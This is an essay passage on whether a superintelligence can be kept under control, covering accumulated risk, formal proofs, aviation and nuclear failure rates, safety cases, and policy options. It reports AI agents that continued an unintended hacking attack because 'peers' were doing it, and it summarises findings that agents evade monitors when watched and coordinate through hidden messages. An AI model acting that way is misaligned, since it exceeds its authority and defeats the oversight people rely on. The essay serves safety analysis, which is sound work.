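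The power to correct a superintelligence could be hard to keep. People would have to notice a mistake, agree that it was one, and act before the AI could stop them or talk them out of it. Proofs can help with part of this. For example, engineers could prove that the software responsible for shutting down a data centre obeys a valid order whatever the AI sends it, but they couldn't prove that anyone would decide to give the order.

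### One in a million, a million times over

The best reason for demanding near-certainty is that small risks accumulate. If each action has a probability p of causing a disaster, and the actions are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p, the chance that a single action causes a disaster, is one in a million, and the AI takes a million actions. The chance of getting through all of them without a disaster is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. An AI that took 1,000 actions a second would take a million in about 17 minutes.

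To keep the total risk of disaster below 1 per cent over a million actions, the risk per action would have to be about one in 100 million. Over a billion actions, it would have to be about one in 100 billion. To support the one in 100 billion figure with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need some 300 billion disaster-free trials that resemble real use.

A proof changes this calculation because it covers every action at once. Suppose a proof rules out a disaster in the model, and its only assumption, about how a processor was designed, has a 1 per cent chance of being false. The total risk is then at most 1 per cent, whether the AI acts once or a billion times. Tests and monitors rarely provide such a limit. A proof has less of an advantage when its assumptions can become false later. A sensor may break on any day, for example, so the risk from it grows over time even with a proof.

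### When the sum is too pessimistic

The figure of 63 per cent relies on the actions being independent, which they probably wouldn't be. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI has a flaw that causes a disaster in one action in 100,000, and a 90 per cent chance that it has no flaw. The average risk per action is still one in a million. But the total risk over a million actions is only about 10 per cent, because an AI without the flaw won't cause a disaster, however many times it acts.

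This is only partly reassuring, since the same dependence can make many systems fail together. Copies of an AI share their flaws, and they can also influence each other. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI agents recognised that people had not intended the attack but continued anyway, and one gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it".

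The risk may also change over time. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century and approaches 100 per cent after that. But if people learn from experience and the risk halves every year, the total never exceeds 2 per cent. Slower progress can be enough in practice. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, disaster is certain in the long run, but the total is about 5 per cent after a century and takes some 10³⁰ years to reach 50 per cent. An argument that something must go wrong eventually is therefore not very informative unless it includes a rate.

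The rate could also go up. Each new version of an AI might be more capable than the last, and experience with the old version may be a poor guide to the new one.

Finally, people can sometimes catch an error before it does much harm. If they stop 99 per cent of the errors that would otherwise lead to a disaster, the 63 per cent falls to about 1 per cent. An imperfect safeguard can therefore help a great deal, which is the main reason to think that control without a complete proof might work.

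It is unclear whether any monitor could catch 99 per cent of a superintelligence's errors. Großmann lists several discouraging findings about monitors for current AI. Classifiers meant to detect malicious instructions did little better than chance on attacks that manipulate an agent's context. Monitoring also becomes less reliable when agents know that someone is watching, and agents can coordinate through messages with hidden meanings. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of accidental errors may therefore catch far fewer deliberate ones. Some errors can be reversed, such as a corrupted database that engineers restore from a backup, but others cannot, such as the release of a virus that has started to spread.

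### Failure rates that regulators accept

Other dangerous industries don't demand certainty. Aviation regulators set explicit limits on failure rates, which they derived from past accidents. Large aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's own systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident of this kind per ten million flight hours. They assumed that about 100 different system failures could each cause a crash, so they limited the probability of each to one in a billion per flight hour.

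The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly aims for each reactor to have no more than one accident that damages its core per 10,000 years of operation. If about 400 reactors around the world all ran at that limit, we should expect one such accident roughly every 25 years.

These industries account for accumulation and still operate, so the first premise is false for aircraft and reactors, at least if control means keeping risk tolerable. But their method would be hard to apply to a superintelligence.

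One difficulty is the size of the loss. An air crash may kill several hundred people, but investigators then find out what went wrong, which makes later aircraft safer. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. Even a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, and would also put every future generation at risk. For that risk to be tolerable, the failure rate would have to be much lower than for aircraft, or the benefits enormous.

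The figures are also harder to obtain. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because thousands of similar pumps have already failed. They have no such record for a superintelligence, which might also fail on purpose. Aviation software poses a milder form of the problem. Showing by tests that software fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Regulators therefore require a strict development process for software instead of a numerical failure rate. Since 2011, an industry standard has described how proofs can replace some of the tests.

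There is also no agreement on what level of risk from AI is tolerable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security professionals in a survey put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey. But the respondents included former government under secretaries and retired generals and admirals, who are unlikely to be unusually timid about taking risks for national advantage.

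### Safety cases

Regulators of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants often combine different kinds of evidence in a *safety case*. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

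For a water tank under the control of an AI, the main claim might be that the tank will not overflow in normal use. The engineers could divide it like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The interlock never opens the valve at readings above 93 litres | A machine-checked proof |
| The sensor is accurate to within 2 litres | Tests of 1,000 sensors |
| The valve closes when the interlock tells it to | Maintenance records |
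| The AI has no other way to open the valve | An expert inspection, and attempts by hired attackers |

The proof does only one of the four jobs, but does it extremely well. The safety case also shows where more work would help most. If the maintenance records are patchy, the owner should fix them before paying for a better proof.

Lee and colleagues count formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, alongside experiments, studies of a system's internal mechanisms, comparisons with other systems, expert judgement, data from actual use, and models or simulations. They also explain why safety cases from older industries don't carry over directly to AI. An aircraft's designers decide what it should do and then build it, whereas an AI's developers find out what it can do after training it. If a company uses someone else's AI model, the supplier may also update it, so that the safety case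 no longer describes the system in use.

Many AI systems also have no agreed standard of correct behaviour. Evaluators then often argue that the AI is no worse than the people or software it replaces, although nobody certified those either. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that putting machine learning safely into physical systems requires a new engineering discipline.

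Two of the most useful arguments that an AI is safe would not work for a superintelligence. Developers of current AI can sometimes argue that their model is unable to do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack, but a superintelligence would by definition be better than the best humans at nearly all such tasks. Developers also couldn't compare it to an earlier superintelligence with a long record, because none would exist. More of the safety case would have to rest on barriers around the AI, and on evidence about its motives that it might be able to fake. Proofs are attractive because they are among the few kinds of evidence that are no weaker when the AI itself produces them.

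### Partial proofs

A partial proof can rule out some of the ways a system might fail, even if it doesn't cover the AI's aims. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* suggests that verification, given the right specification, may be the strongest protection against superintelligent systems whose plans people can't foresee, because nobody has to guess how an attacker will act.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, applies this idea to the infrastructure used to train and run AI. Agents may act in ways people can't fully monitor, so the agenda recommends proving security properties that hold whatever the agents do. It also predicts that AI coding agents will make these proofs practical for many more components.

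*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* is enthusiastic about this kind of work but notes that a verified component still sits among unverified ones, so the defences as a whole remain "swiss cheese". It describes an AI control researcher who said their survival plan relied heavily on SSH, a widely used program for secure connections between computers, and asked for someone to make sure it wasn't broken.

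SSH is a good target for a proof. It is ordinary software, a published standard already describes much of its intended behaviour, and an AI that could break SSH might get into many of the computers people use to contain it. Verifying SSH would leave a dangerous AI with fewer ways to escape, though it wouldn't make the AI safe.

### Three policies

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to build and run only what they can prove safe. Replying to Dickson under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro said he expected the change from today's technology to provably safe systems to be very difficult, possibly with "great hardship and loss of life".

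The specification determines which systems this policy would permit. If "safe" means that a program respects a few security rules, many systems could pass, including some dangerous ones. If it means that an AI will never harm anyone, nothing would pass, and the policy would amount to a ban on advanced AI. The policy would also work only if nearly everyone with powerful hardware complied, since a single unverified superintelligence might cause a disaster.

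Others oppose building a superintelligence. This position follows naturally from Yampolskiy's argument. MIRI, the research institute that did much of the early work on self-trust, reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Großmann quotes its 2026 statement that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved the alignment problem. The open *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable.

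MIRI and the open letter would allow a superintelligence under certain conditions, but if Yampolskiy is right, they will never be met. Großmann thinks MIRI's condition rests on a mistake, because he doubts that anyone can solve alignment once and for all. In his view, safety needs continuous technical, political and institutional work as AI and society change each other.

Someone who thinks that control is possible in principle can still argue for a ban on building a superintelligence, on the grounds that present evidence is too weak and the potential loss too great. This position is stronger than Yampolskiy's because a clever new design wouldn't refute it, but its proponents do have to specify what evidence would be enough.

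The third policy is to combine partial proofs with other evidence and to extend the proofs as far as possible. Ammann (2026) argues that people's ability to verify software has fallen far behind AI agents' ability to write it, since agents can produce in an hour what once took teams of programmers months. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes a future in which stronger guarantees allow AI to work in areas where people now have to oversee every step. It divides the work between long-term research on foundations and teams that apply existing methods to real problems.

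For ordinary AI, this last policy has the most support from experience, because aviation does something similar. For a superintelligence, it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. A developer could present a verified sandbox, a good test record and a favourable expert review, and still have little evidence about what the AI would do with real power. A partial proof could even make matters worse if people relied on it to run a system they would otherwise have left switched off. Much therefore depends on whether a regulator can reject a safety case and keep the system from running, because otherwise the developer decides how much evidence is enough.
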